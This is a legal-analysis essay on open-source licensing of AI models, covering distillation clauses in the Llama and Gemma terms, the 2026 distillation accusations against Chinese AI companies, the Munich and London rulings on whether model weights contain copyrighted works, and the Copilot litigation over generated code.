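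Kühn, the GPL enforcer who also wrote about Bionic, gave four replies for the Software Freedom Conservancy:

- The AI systems in wide use are not free software anyway, and GitHub did not name one whose release the law would prevent.
- MIT and similar licences let a distributor add terms, so a company could release a model under MIT with an extra term that satisfies the Act.
- The GPL already ends when somebody violates it, and section 12 would stop distribution by anyone who could not obey both the GPL and the Act.
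- If a court still found a conflict, a simple addition to section 7 of the GPL could resolve it.

Kühn's first reply is his best practical point, but it does not address the legal one. Alibaba's Apache 2.0 licence for a model is irrevocable whether or not anyone considers the model free software. Black Forest Labs has itself released an image model under Apache 2.0, though the Act would apply only if the company's system had enough users.

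His second reply partly concedes GitHub's case. A developer can add a termination clause to the MIT licence, but that makes it a custom licence that restricts how people modify the model, and the Open Source Initiative would be unlikely to approve it. A developer covered by the Act could publish the weights but could not use a standard open-source licence unchanged.

The reply about the GPL has a similar weakness. Someone who removes an AI-generated label from a GPL model and publishes the new version with its source has not broken the GPL, so the licence does not end. Section 12 avoids a contradiction by stopping distribution, which is not what people who want open models hope for. Section 7 does not list this kind of clause among the terms developers may add, so recipients could delete it as a further restriction until the Foundation revised the licence.

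The conflict would still be narrower in practice than GitHub's objection implies. A developer would have to act only if it knew about the change and could identify who made it, and most people who download weights are anonymous. If the developer did identify a licensee and ended its permission, the bill would require the licensee to stop using the model. That duty would come from the state, so it would apply even if nobody owned copyright in the weights.

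## Distillation: when outputs are used to build another model

The comparison between models and the Linux kernel is weakest when someone trains a new model on another model's outputs. Making system calls doesn't produce a new kernel, so anyone who wants a replacement has to write one, as Microsoft did for the first version of its Windows Subsystem for Linux, which handled Linux programs' system calls with Microsoft's code. But a model's answers can be used directly as training examples, so a company that collects enough of them can build a substitute without understanding how the original works.

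In distillation, developers use the outputs of one model, the teacher, to build another, the student. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a small student can gain a large teacher's abilities with "minimal performance loss". The disputes are about distilling somebody else's model. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out.

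### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model gives a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.07 and Melbourne 0.03, while a half-trained student gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, the training code can measure the student's error as

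L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. Here L is about 0.757. The lowest it can go is 0.386, which it reaches only when the student's three probabilities match the teacher's. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce L over a very large number of passages.

Many commercial services return only text, so the developer trains the student on the teacher's answers like any other text, treating each token the teacher picked as the correct one. If the teacher completes the sentence 100 times and picks Canberra 90 times, Sydney 7 times and Melbourne 3 times, the student's average error over those answers is again 0.757. Both methods therefore push the student towards the same probabilities, but training on text alone takes more requests.

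The developer doesn't copy any numbers from the teacher's weight file in either case. If the toy function 2x + 5 is the teacher, a student with the structure k(mx + n) could finish training with k = 4, m = 0.5 and n = 1.25. It would then give the teacher's answer for every x, though neither 2 nor 5 is among its parameters. A student with the structure ax + b would end up with 2 and 5, but only because no other pair of numbers gives the right answers. Large networks can behave very similarly with completely different weights, and a student is often much smaller than its teacher, so their weights don't correspond one to one.

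A developer could instead delete half of the teacher's layers and train what remains. That student does contain the teacher's weights, and a licence would apply to it as it would to any other modified copy.

An ordinary student model is therefore unlikely to be a derivative work of its teacher under the American test, which is whether the new work incorporates part of the old one. Even if the student has memorised some of the teacher's answers, the teacher's developer probably owns no copyright in them. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if outputs can't be copyrighted.

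AI companies also have a reason not to press the copyright argument. If a student model counted as a derivative of its teacher, authors could argue that the companies' own models are derivatives of the books they were trained on.

### From Llama 2 to Gemma

Since copyright probably doesn't cover distillation, developers who want to control it have written clauses about it into their terms. Meta's Llama 2 licence forbids using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 itself and its derivatives. Llama 3 came out in April 2024 with the same ban.

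Three months later, Llama 3.1 dropped it. Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, compared the two texts line by line. The Llama 3 licence already required anyone who used Llama to train another model and distributed that model to start its name with "Llama 3". The 3.1 licence shortened this to "Llama" and extended the duty to models trained on Llama's "outputs or results".

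Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of a developer who generates training data with Llama 3.1 and trains its own model on it. The new model's name must begin with "Llama", but the developer doesn't have to display the "Built with Llama" label, because the new model "may not be based on or incorporate Llama". Meta therefore accepts that a distilled model need not be a derivative. The duty to pass on the Llama licence applies to Llama, its derivatives and products that contain them, so the developer probably doesn't have to give the licence to people who download the new model. If one of them renamed the model, they would not seem to have broken any promise.

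Meta's FAQ also describes the old ban more broadly than the licence does. It says Llama 2's outputs could not be used to train any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise", but the licence mentions only large language models. A company that trained a small spam filter on labels from Llama 2 would not break the ban in the licence it had agreed to, although the FAQ describes such training as prohibited.

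Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover models before Gemma 4, define a distilled model as a derivative if somebody made it by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". Anyone who distributes such a model, or hosts it for others, must pass on Google's terms and its list of banned uses, but may add their own terms and keep the training code private. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* define derivatives in almost the same words.

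The spam filter is probably not a derivative of Gemma either, since it can't do most of what Gemma does. A general chatbot trained on Gemma's answers would be. Llama 3.1's naming rule, as worded, applies whether or not the new model performs like Llama, so a spam filter trained on Llama 3.1's outputs would need a name like "Llama Spam Filter".

Apache 2.0 and MIT have no clause on training with outputs, and OpenMDW rules out any conditions on outputs. The GPL wouldn't stop a company from training a student model on a GPL model's answers and selling the student as a closed product either. The drafters of a copyleft licence for models therefore have to decide whether to add a duty that covers distillation, as ModelGo did.

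### The Open Source Definition

Contributors to the Open Source Initiative's forum debated such a duty in *Distillation and OSS Licensing*. The discussion began with a clause from a draft licence that counted a model as a derivative if it was developed by transferring patterns from the original's weights or outputs to get similar behaviour. The licence would allow distillation but require anyone who distributed the student model to use the same licence. The contributor who opened the discussion asked whether this would breach point 6 or point 9 of the Open Source Definition.

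Under point 6, a licence must not stop people from using the program in a particular field, such as business. Llama 2's ban seems to breach this, because building language models is a field. A share-alike duty probably doesn't, since anybody may distil the model for any purpose if they share the result. Two contributors saw little difficulty with point 6.

Point 9 caused more disagreement. It forbids restrictions on other software distributed alongside the licensed program. Read literally, it does not cover a student distributed without its teacher, but its purpose seems to be to keep a licence from governing independent work. The contributor who had opened the discussion compared the clause to a drawing program that imposed licence conditions on every image its users made, which nobody would accept as open source.

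The main defender of the clause replied that the drawing program would be trying to control its users' own creative work, whereas the clause covers only a new model that depends technically on the licensed one. The defender added that the duty would come from a contract the user accepted when they downloaded the model, not from copyright in the outputs.

This answers the critic's comparison as stated, but a slightly different drawing program is harder to distinguish. Suppose its licence let users do what they liked with their pictures, but required them to share the source of any competing program they worked out how to write by using those pictures. Free-software developers would probably object to that too. The Free Software Foundation makes no such claim for GCC, since its library exception lets people sell even a rival compiler on closed terms if they used no closed software alongside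 GCC to compile it.

The best argument for the clause is the practical one that distillation makes copyleft easier to avoid. Copyleft has always allowed people to write an independent program that does the same job, but replacing something as large as Linux takes so much work that almost no one has tried. Distillation greatly reduces the work of replacing a model. Without such a clause, a copyleft licence on a model might bind only the companies that find fine-tuning more convenient than distilling.

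### Answers found on the web

The contract argument works only if the distiller accepted the licence. Suppose a university releases a model under the draft clause. A blogger downloads it, accepts the terms, and posts 200,000 of its answers to cooking questions on a public website. A food company collects the answers, trains a recipe assistant on them, and sells it as a closed product.

The food company never downloaded the model or saw its licence, so it made no promise to the university. The blogger did make that promise and has kept it, because they distributed answers and not a distilled model. So nobody in the chain has to share anything. The clause's defender conceded on the forum that contractual terms don't bind someone who only scrapes public outputs.

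The university could try to close the gap by requiring the blogger to attach the licence to every answer they publish. But that would impose conditions on ordinary outputs, as the drawing program did, and the defender had insisted that the clause would not do this. It might not work anyway, since the food company could ignore a notice on answers that nobody owns.

Google's terms probably do not avoid the problem. They are written to bind anyone who uses a derivative of Gemma, and the definition of a derivative applies regardless of how the trainer got the outputs. On this reading, someone who trained an imitation of Gemma on answers from the web would accept Google's terms by running their own model. A court would be unlikely to find an agreement if that person had never seen the terms.

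Even a distiller who clicked "I agree" may have a defence. Henderson and Lemley expect American courts to be especially reluctant to enforce contractual bans on competing models. A share-alike duty is milder than a ban, but it still restricts the distribution of something the licensor doesn't own. In Europe, the directive on computer programs voids any contract term that stops a lawful user from observing a running program to work out the ideas behind it. To rely on this, a distiller would have to persuade a court that a model is a program and that training a student model counts as observing it.

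Closed services have an advantage here because customers can reach the model only through an account. The Google terms that Databricks publishes for its customers forbid using outputs to develop "a similar or competing product or service". *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* finds similar conditions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and SpaceXAI, and argues that breaking them could also be theft of a trade secret. American trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, but on this view only by someone who owns the product outright, and a customer of an online service only has permission to use the outputs on stated conditions. The argument doesn't help a developer who has published the weights, since they are no longer secret.

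Third parties can also obtain outputs from closed services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude that it had bought from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through other companies' apps and routing services, which recorded the conversations and sold them. Lawfare calls such logs a "happy by-product" of reselling access to models. The intermediaries may well have broken Anthropic's terms, but a buyer who had never used Claude would be in much the same position as the food company. SenseTime is a less clear example, because Anthropic says SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software.

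### Proving that a model is a student

A fine-tuned model's weights usually remain close enough to the originals to show which model they came from. A student model's weights provide no comparable evidence. Its behaviour provides some, for instance if it introduces itself by the teacher's name. But the web is full of text from popular models, so a developer who trained on ordinary web pages could get the same result by accident. The clause's defender on the forum thought that proving a particular student's origin would cost so much that the clause might deter few people.

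Companies that run their models as a service can look for evidence in their records. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, technical signs in the infrastructure they used and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies in the industry had seen the same activity on their services. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

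A developer who publishes weights has none of this, because people run the model on their own computers. Meta tells users that it can't see Llama's inputs or outputs unless they send or publish them. Somebody could distil a copyleft model in private, and the developer might never have reason to suspect it.

### The allegations of 2026

Anthropic complained in February that the companies had broken its terms of service and its ban on access from China, but it did not allege copyright infringement. Earlier that month, Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) quoted a memo to American lawmakers in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US companies.

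In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusation was an attempt to hold China back.

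By September, Anthropic had named seven companies. It gave no count for SenseTime, and its figures for the others cover different lengths of time:

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
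| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

These numbers don't show how much text went into anyone's training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers, and that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges. Alibaba also used Claude for general research and development. Anthropic has better evidence of training where companies used Claude to build the training system, as it says SenseTime did, because Anthropic could see what the software was for. Outsiders can't check most of this, since the records belong to Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

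The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to establish what a model was trained on. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. Within days, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable", Anthropic's top generally available model, to develop it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected that there was no evidence for this. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

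On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Independent researchers had also published findings that, according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, implicated Moonshot and Zhipu.

Anthropic's September report supports Kratsios's claim that Moonshot distilled Claude, but not his more specific claim about Fable and K3. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot harvested Claude's reasoning to train its models, but the requests it describes went mostly to Opus, a different Claude model from Fable. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up.

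China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), its spokesperson said that they lacked "any actual evidence" and had "no legal backing", and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. If those companies used a model under the MIT licence, such as DeepSeek's R1, they had permission from its developer, on the sole condition that they keep a notice with any copies of the model. Distilling with permission is different from breaking the terms of a closed service, but that difference doesn't resolve the ministry's complaint about evidence.

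Downloading Kimi K3 or a Qwen model does not create an agreement with Anthropic. Even if Anthropic proved every allegation, it would have trouble stopping people from using the weights, because it would have to show that the files contain something it owns. A government could go further. According to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), both houses of Congress were advancing bills on distillation by May, and American officials threatened sanctions in July. The Chinese ministry noted that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

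## The Munich and London rulings on whether weights contain copies

A model's developer can license only the rights it owns. If a file of weights contains a copy of someone else's song or program, anyone who publishes the file also distributes that work and needs its owner's permission, whatever licence the developer chose. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether weights contain such copies. The London court found that an image generator's weights contained no copies of a photo agency's pictures, while the Munich court found that OpenAI's language models contained copies of nine song lyrics.

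### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics. According to TechnoLlama, a blog by the copyright scholar Andrés Guadamuz, GEMA turned off web search so that ChatGPT could not look the songs up, then asked simple questions, such as what the chorus of a song was. It put some questions to GPT-4 and others to custom versions of GPT-4o that it had told to act as a "lyrics expert". ChatGPT produced just over 70 words of "Über den Wolken", 25 consecutive words of "36 Grad", and as few as 15 words of some other songs, partly mixed with invented text.

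OpenAI did not deny training on the lyrics. It argued that its models hold only patterns learned from the training data as a whole, and that users are responsible for the answers to their prompts. The court rejected both arguments. Its central finding, in Taylor Wessing's (2025) translation, was that the lyrics are "reproducibly contained in the model". The judges thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the model's output to match them by coincidence, and they did not need to know how the weights stored them. According to CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2026), it also made no difference that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread over many parameters. Under EU law, something can be a copy even if people need technical help to perceive the work, as they do with a DVD.

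Guadamuz accepts that ChatGPT reproduced parts of the songs, but calls the outputs "underwhelming" and doubts that every court would treat such short extracts as substantial. The Munich court also inferred more than the evidence supports when it described the lyrics as incorporated in their entirety, because an output containing 15 words of a song shows only that the model contains those 15 words.

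Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, both in its answers and in its models, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI must also pay damages. When Guadamuz later asked ChatGPT for "Über den Wolken", it refused. Refusing does not remove the lyrics from the weights, and a developer who has published weights can't make other people's copies refuse.

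### The exception for text and data mining

OpenAI also relied on the EU exception that lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. The court accepted that this exception applies to language models in principle. It covers the copies a developer makes while collecting texts and converting them into a form the training code can read. Learning grammar or common combinations of words from those texts is not copying. But the court held that memorising a lyric goes beyond analysing it, because the author's own words, which the author sells for a living, end up in the model.

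The judges added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works. Guadamuz objects that memorisation can occur but doesn't always. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes three ways to reduce it:

- Developers can remove duplicates from the data, since models mostly memorise what they see often.
- During training, they can leave out randomly chosen tokens from the predictions the model must learn, so that it never learns a whole passage.
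- After training, they can try to make the model "unlearn" a particular text.

None of these methods is completely reliable, so the exception would cover hardly any training if the court's remark were read strictly. Applying the exception work by work would be more sensible. A developer would then be liable for a poem that its model reproduces, but not for articles that left no recognisable trace.

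### Getty's photographs in London

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to D Young & Co's *The future of AI and copyright law*, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it took place outside the United Kingdom. That left a claim that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, this term includes an imported article that would have infringed copyright if made in Britain. Getty argued that the weights were such an article because training the model in Britain would have required copying Getty's photographs.

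The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that an "article" can be intangible, so a file in the cloud qualifies. But she held that "an infringing copy must be a copy", and that making copies while producing the article is not enough. She referred to *Sony v Ball*, an earlier case in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's pictures.

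She relied on expert evidence that such models learn statistics about images instead of storing them. The training set took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of about 64,000 to 1. At that ratio, a 40-kilobyte picture would correspond to five bits of the weights, fewer than a computer normally uses for one letter.

The comparison proves that the weights can't contain all the pictures, but they could still contain some. The 3.44 gigabytes could hold 86,000 files of 40 kilobytes, if the model learned nothing else. The judge accepted that models can memorise images that occur very often in the data, but Getty had not shown that this had happened to any of the photographs it was suing over.

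Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some versions of Stable Diffusion generated pictures with something like a Getty or iStock watermark. This fits the experts' account, since the same watermark appears on a vast number of pictures, while a particular photograph may appear only a few times.

### How far the evidence explains the results

Taylor Wessing considers the two courts' reasoning comparable and attributes the different results to proof. MediaLaws is more cautious because the English judge applied a different statute and EU case law did not bind her.

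If GEMA had brought the Munich court only evidence like Getty's, the size of the training set and some outputs with a familiar logo, it would have lost, because the court's finding depended on recognisable lyrics. How the London court would have ruled on GEMA's evidence is harder to predict. The judge asked whether the weights had ever "contained" a copy, and a model that recites a verse without web access seems to contain that verse. But she also wrote that the model does not "store" the works, and Stability could have argued that a tendency to produce certain words is not storage. The evidence therefore explains why GEMA won and Getty lost, but the courts might still disagree about a model that both knew had memorised something.

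Some critics think the Munich court defined a copy too broadly. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* asks whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as a reproduction. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog The IPKat, proposes that a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. This test would probably not have helped OpenAI, since typing a question is the normal way to use a chatbot. It might protect a developer whose model outputs a text only after an expert has attacked it for a week.

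### GEMA v. Suno

On 31 July 2026, the same Munich chamber ruled on a more difficult set of facts in GEMA's case against Suno, an American song generator. The case concerned the music, not the lyrics, of six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Conventus Law reports that GEMA entered only the lyrics, a style and the title, and repeated each prompt unchanged between 4 and 176 times until Suno produced something close to the original tune.

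Suno replied that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA was claiming only six works, which also answers the 220-terabyte comparison. Suno also said that GEMA had provoked the results. The court disagreed because the prompts contained nothing about the melody, and repeating a prompt does not change the model's probabilities. The court's reasoning about the evidence is convincing because people can set the same words to countless tunes, so even one close match in 176 attempts is very unlikely to be luck.

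The judges relaxed their earlier standard, holding that a model can contain a copy of a work without reproducing it completely. They compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards some of the sound but is still a copy of the song. They again refused to apply the data-mining exception, this time also because Suno had bypassed YouTube's download protection.

The most important finding for open-weight models is that Suno infringed simply by offering its model to the public. Users could retrieve the memorised songs, and it did not matter whether anyone did. A developer who puts such weights online for download offers the public at least as much. But the court also relied on Suno's control over the service and its infrastructure, and a developer who only publishes weights does not run other people's prompts. Responsibility for a particular infringing output would more naturally fall on whoever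 hosts the model.

American courts have yet to decide whether weights can be copies. The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training, which took place in the United States, and rejected fair use, but it left this question open. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find a copy in a model only if the work is "straightforward to extract". Under that test, a model probably contains a copy of a lyric that it outputs on request, but may not contain a copy of a tune that it outputs once in 176 attempts. Lemley and Cooper consider this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, though he had no clients in the field when the article came out.

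### The appeals and the EU Court of Justice

None of the three judgments is final. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, noted on the day of the Suno ruling that the ruling was not yet final and that OpenAI's appeal was still pending. In London, the trial judge gave Getty permission to appeal on what she called a "novel and important" point. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in 2026.

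The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for Germany, but not for Britain. In 2025 the Munich court expected it to do so in *Like Company v Google*, a case referred by a Hungarian court. Like Company, which publishes news websites, accuses Google of using its articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions.

An Advocate General advises the Court before it rules. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November 2026, Szpunar recommended that the Court decline to answer the two questions about training. His reasons were that nothing showed Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and that the special right of press publishers covers only online uses, which training is not. He discussed training anyway, including the status of the finished model, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional. *EuGH-Gutachten*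 (Cornelißen, 2026) reports one of these views, that the exception for data mining usually covers training as long as the developer had lawful access to the works and did not, for example, take them from pirate sites.

The Court often follows such opinions but does not have to. The case was still pending in mid-November (Schrepel, 2026, *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*). If the Court accepts the advice, it will rule on chatbots that retrieve news articles from the web, and it will leave memorisation in weights for another case, perhaps one of GEMA's.

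### A model that recites Linux 1.0

The models in these cases reproduced a tiny part of their training data, but the programmer mjbommar has built one that does nothing except reproduce its training data. *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model* describes this language model, which has five million parameters and memorises and reproduces the source code of Linux 1.0, from 1994. The training pipeline and the weights are under the MIT licence. mjbommar made the model to protest against a draft of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. It met every requirement of the draft, although the kernel is under GPL version 2.

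Five million parameters have enough room for the source code of Linux 1.0, so Getty's problem with size does not arise here. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 10 megabytes. Linux 1.0 had about 176,000 lines, which leaves about 57 bytes per line, more than an average line of C needs.

On the Munich court's reasoning, the weights are a copy of Linux because they contain the kernel in a form that can be reproduced. The London court would probably agree, since the owner could prove that the weights contain a copy, which Getty could not. The MIT label then does not affect the kernel developers' rights, and anyone who distributes the weights has to follow the GPL. That would be easy here, since the pipeline is already public and the programmer could replace the MIT licence file with the GPL.

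mjbommar also asks whether somebody could drop 5% of a program's files, compress the rest and choose a new licence. Clearly not, because 95% of the program would still be there. A model that could emit only 5% of Linux 1.0 would be a closer case, but that is still 8,800 lines, and a court would very likely consider them a substantial part of the kernel. It would not help the developer that Linux made up a minute share of the training data. Infringement depends on how much of the owner's work someone has taken, and not on how much of the new product consists of it. A compression library that accounts for one token in 50 million can still be in the weights from beginning to end.

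### Training as compression

mjbommar calls the Linux model a compressed version of the kernel. Franceschelli and colleagues argue that this is true of training in general. The training algorithm compresses the data into weights, inference decompresses it, and the prompt is the key that determines what comes out.

Researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on a famous sentence by the linguist Noam Chomsky, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". A model that had learned only English would give this nonsense a low probability. After "Colorless", Llama gave "green" a probability of 0.2, against 0.003 for "red" or "blue", and it gave each of the remaining words more than 0.9. Multiplying these probabilities shows that the model completes the sentence from its first word at least one time in seven, so it had evidently memorised the quotation.

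From this they derive a chain:

1. The weights are a copy or a derivative work of the training data.
2. A fine-tuned model is a derivative of the original weights and of the new training data.
3. An output is a derivative of the weights, and therefore of the training data.
4. A model trained on such outputs adds another link, so distillation would not break the chain.

They conclude that data-mining exceptions may permit training, but that generating an output would still require permission from the training data's owners.

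The first step is right for works the model has memorised but doesn't follow for the rest. Llama 3's training data contained 15 trillion tokens, which take at least 17 bits each, or 255 trillion bits in total. The weights take up 1.12 trillion bits. Franceschelli and colleagues print both totals a million times too high, but the ratio of about 228 to 1 is correct. No method can shrink ordinary text that far without losing most of it. A few passages, like Chomsky's sentence, survive word for word, and the other passages contribute to general patterns.

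The toy function 2x + 5 gives the right answer for both of the examples it learned from, but it does not contain them. A different pair, such as 5 for x = 0 and 25 for x = 10, would have produced the same parameters, so nobody can tell from the function which pair it learned from. The function contains a rule that fits all four examples, and copyright does not protect rules. A lyric is different because no general rule about German leads to the second verse of "Über den Wolken".

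Later steps have the same weakness, because a derivative work has to contain something protected from the earlier work, and each step can lose that material. If a base model has memorised a lyric, a fine-tuned version probably still contains it, since fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly, but an adapter in a separate file does not. A letter the fine-tuned model writes about a broken kettle contains no part of the lyric. American courts have been unwilling to accept the whole chain. Lemley and Cooper cite two cases, *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges dismissed claims that a model is a derivative work simply because of its training. They also cite *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which a judge dismissed the claim that every output is a derivative work.

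The chain would also make the fifteen lines of merge sort a derivative of every song, novel and program in the training data, under licences that nobody could satisfy all at once. Compression is a good description only of how a model holds the texts it can recite.

### What the rulings imply for GPL code

Suppose an American company trains a model on public code and publishes the weights under Apache 2.0. When a user asks for the main file of a GPL-licensed compression library, the model writes out 400 lines of it almost word for word.

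| | Munich reasoning | London reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes weights that can recite the library | It distributes a copy, so it must follow the GPL | Probably the same, if the owner can prove that the weights contain the code |
| The company keeps those weights on its own servers abroad | The owner's claim concerns the copies that reach users | Nobody has imported the weights |
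| The model has learned only general habits from the library | The weights contain no copy | The weights contain no copy |

In the first case, the Apache licence covers whatever rights the company has, but not the library. The GPL would permit distribution only if the entire file of weights were under the GPL, since nobody can separate the library from the rest of the model. The company would also have to supply the source, though it is unclear what counts as source for weights. If the model has also memorised song lyrics, licensing the weights under the GPL would not be enough, because the company has no right to put the lyrics under the GPL. Its realistic choices are to retrain without the library or to make the model unlearn it. The library's owner would have to identify their own lines, which Hellwig failed to do in his case against VMware. A prompt that makes the model output 400 of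 those lines would make this much easier.

A company that hosts a model is in a better legal position if the model has memorised GPL code than if it has memorised lyrics. OpenAI had no permission to keep GEMA's songs in its weights, but a company may keep a memorised GPL library on its own servers, just as the retailer could keep its changed program private. Legal problems start when the model outputs the code to users without the licence. The Suno ruling might let the copyright owner act earlier, because the court treated offering a model that can deliver a work as itself an infringement. The company would rely on the GPL's network loophole in response.

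If a model has learned only coding habits, neither ruling gives the library's owner a claim over the weights, even if the company trained it only on GPL code. A programmer who used the proposed Contextual Copyleft licence would then have to rely on the copying done during training. Getty could not do this in London because Stability had trained its model outside the UK.

British law is also milder towards people who only download a model. Someone who imports an infringing copy is liable only if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. A British firm that downloaded the weights in good faith would probably not be liable until the library's owner wrote to it and showed it the 400 lines.

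## Copilot and AI rewrites: when generated code derives from existing code

Most programmers who use a coding model distribute the code it generates but never its weights. That code can contain somebody else's work even if the weights stay on a company's servers. American courts would probably judge generated code by the test they use for code that people write. The copyright owner must show that the defendant had access to the original and that the new code is substantially similar to its protected parts.

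### Access and substantial similarity

The owner has to show access because copyright forbids copying, and two programmers who independently write the same function have not copied each other. For generated code, access would usually mean that the original was in the training data or the prompt. An owner can rarely see either, but a long enough match makes coincidence implausible, as it did for the lyrics in Munich. Posting the code online may not be enough to show access, since Debevoise's *Copyright’s Big Year* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit has tightened the standard for alleging it, with social media in mind. It is also unclear whether a user who has never seen a program counts as having "access" to it if the model's developer trained on it.

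In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a federal appeals court in New York set out three steps for deciding whether two programs are similar in the relevant way:

1. The court describes the original at several levels of detail, from its general purpose down to its individual lines.
2. At each level, it filters out whatever copyright does not protect, such as methods, standard techniques, public-domain material, and code that efficiency or an outside requirement dictates.
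3. It compares what remains with the new program.

Suppose a GPL program for bicycle couriers contains a 60-line function that calculates the price of a delivery. Two programmers each ask a model for a function that prices courier deliveries. The first gets 60 lines that match the original except for two variable names. The second gets 35 lines that calculate the price in the same way but are written quite differently.

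| Part of the original | Does copyright protect it? | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging by distance, with a night surcharge and a maximum price | No, this is a method | Same | Same |
| The sales tax rate | No, the law dictates it | Same | Same |
| Code for reading the time of day | No, this is a standard technique | Same | Same |
| The order and grouping of the calculations | Possibly, if efficiency did not dictate them | Same | Different |
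| The wording of the code and comments | Yes, where the author had a real choice | Nearly the same | Different |

The first output still shares most of the author's expression after the filtering, so the programmer would probably have to follow the GPL to distribute it. The second shares no protected expression, so the programmer who uses it has no obligation to the author, even if the model learned the method from the author's program.

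Courts in the western United States may change how they compare two works. Debevoise reports that in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, a case involving a tattoo artist, Ninth Circuit judges sharply questioned the court's "intrinsic" test, which asks whether an ordinary person would find the works similar overall.

### Doe v. GitHub

Copilot is a subscription service from GitHub and OpenAI that generates code in response to a programmer's prompts. Several anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot's training data included every public repository on GitHub. Their complaint gives examples in which Copilot reproduced their code "essentially verbatim", without the names, copyright notices and licence terms that accompanied it on GitHub.

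The programmers' claim that reached the Ninth Circuit was brought under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, not for copyright infringement. That section forbids intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name or a licence notice. Most open-source licences require people to keep this information with any copy. If the claim had succeeded, a programmer could have sued over the missing notice without proving infringement.

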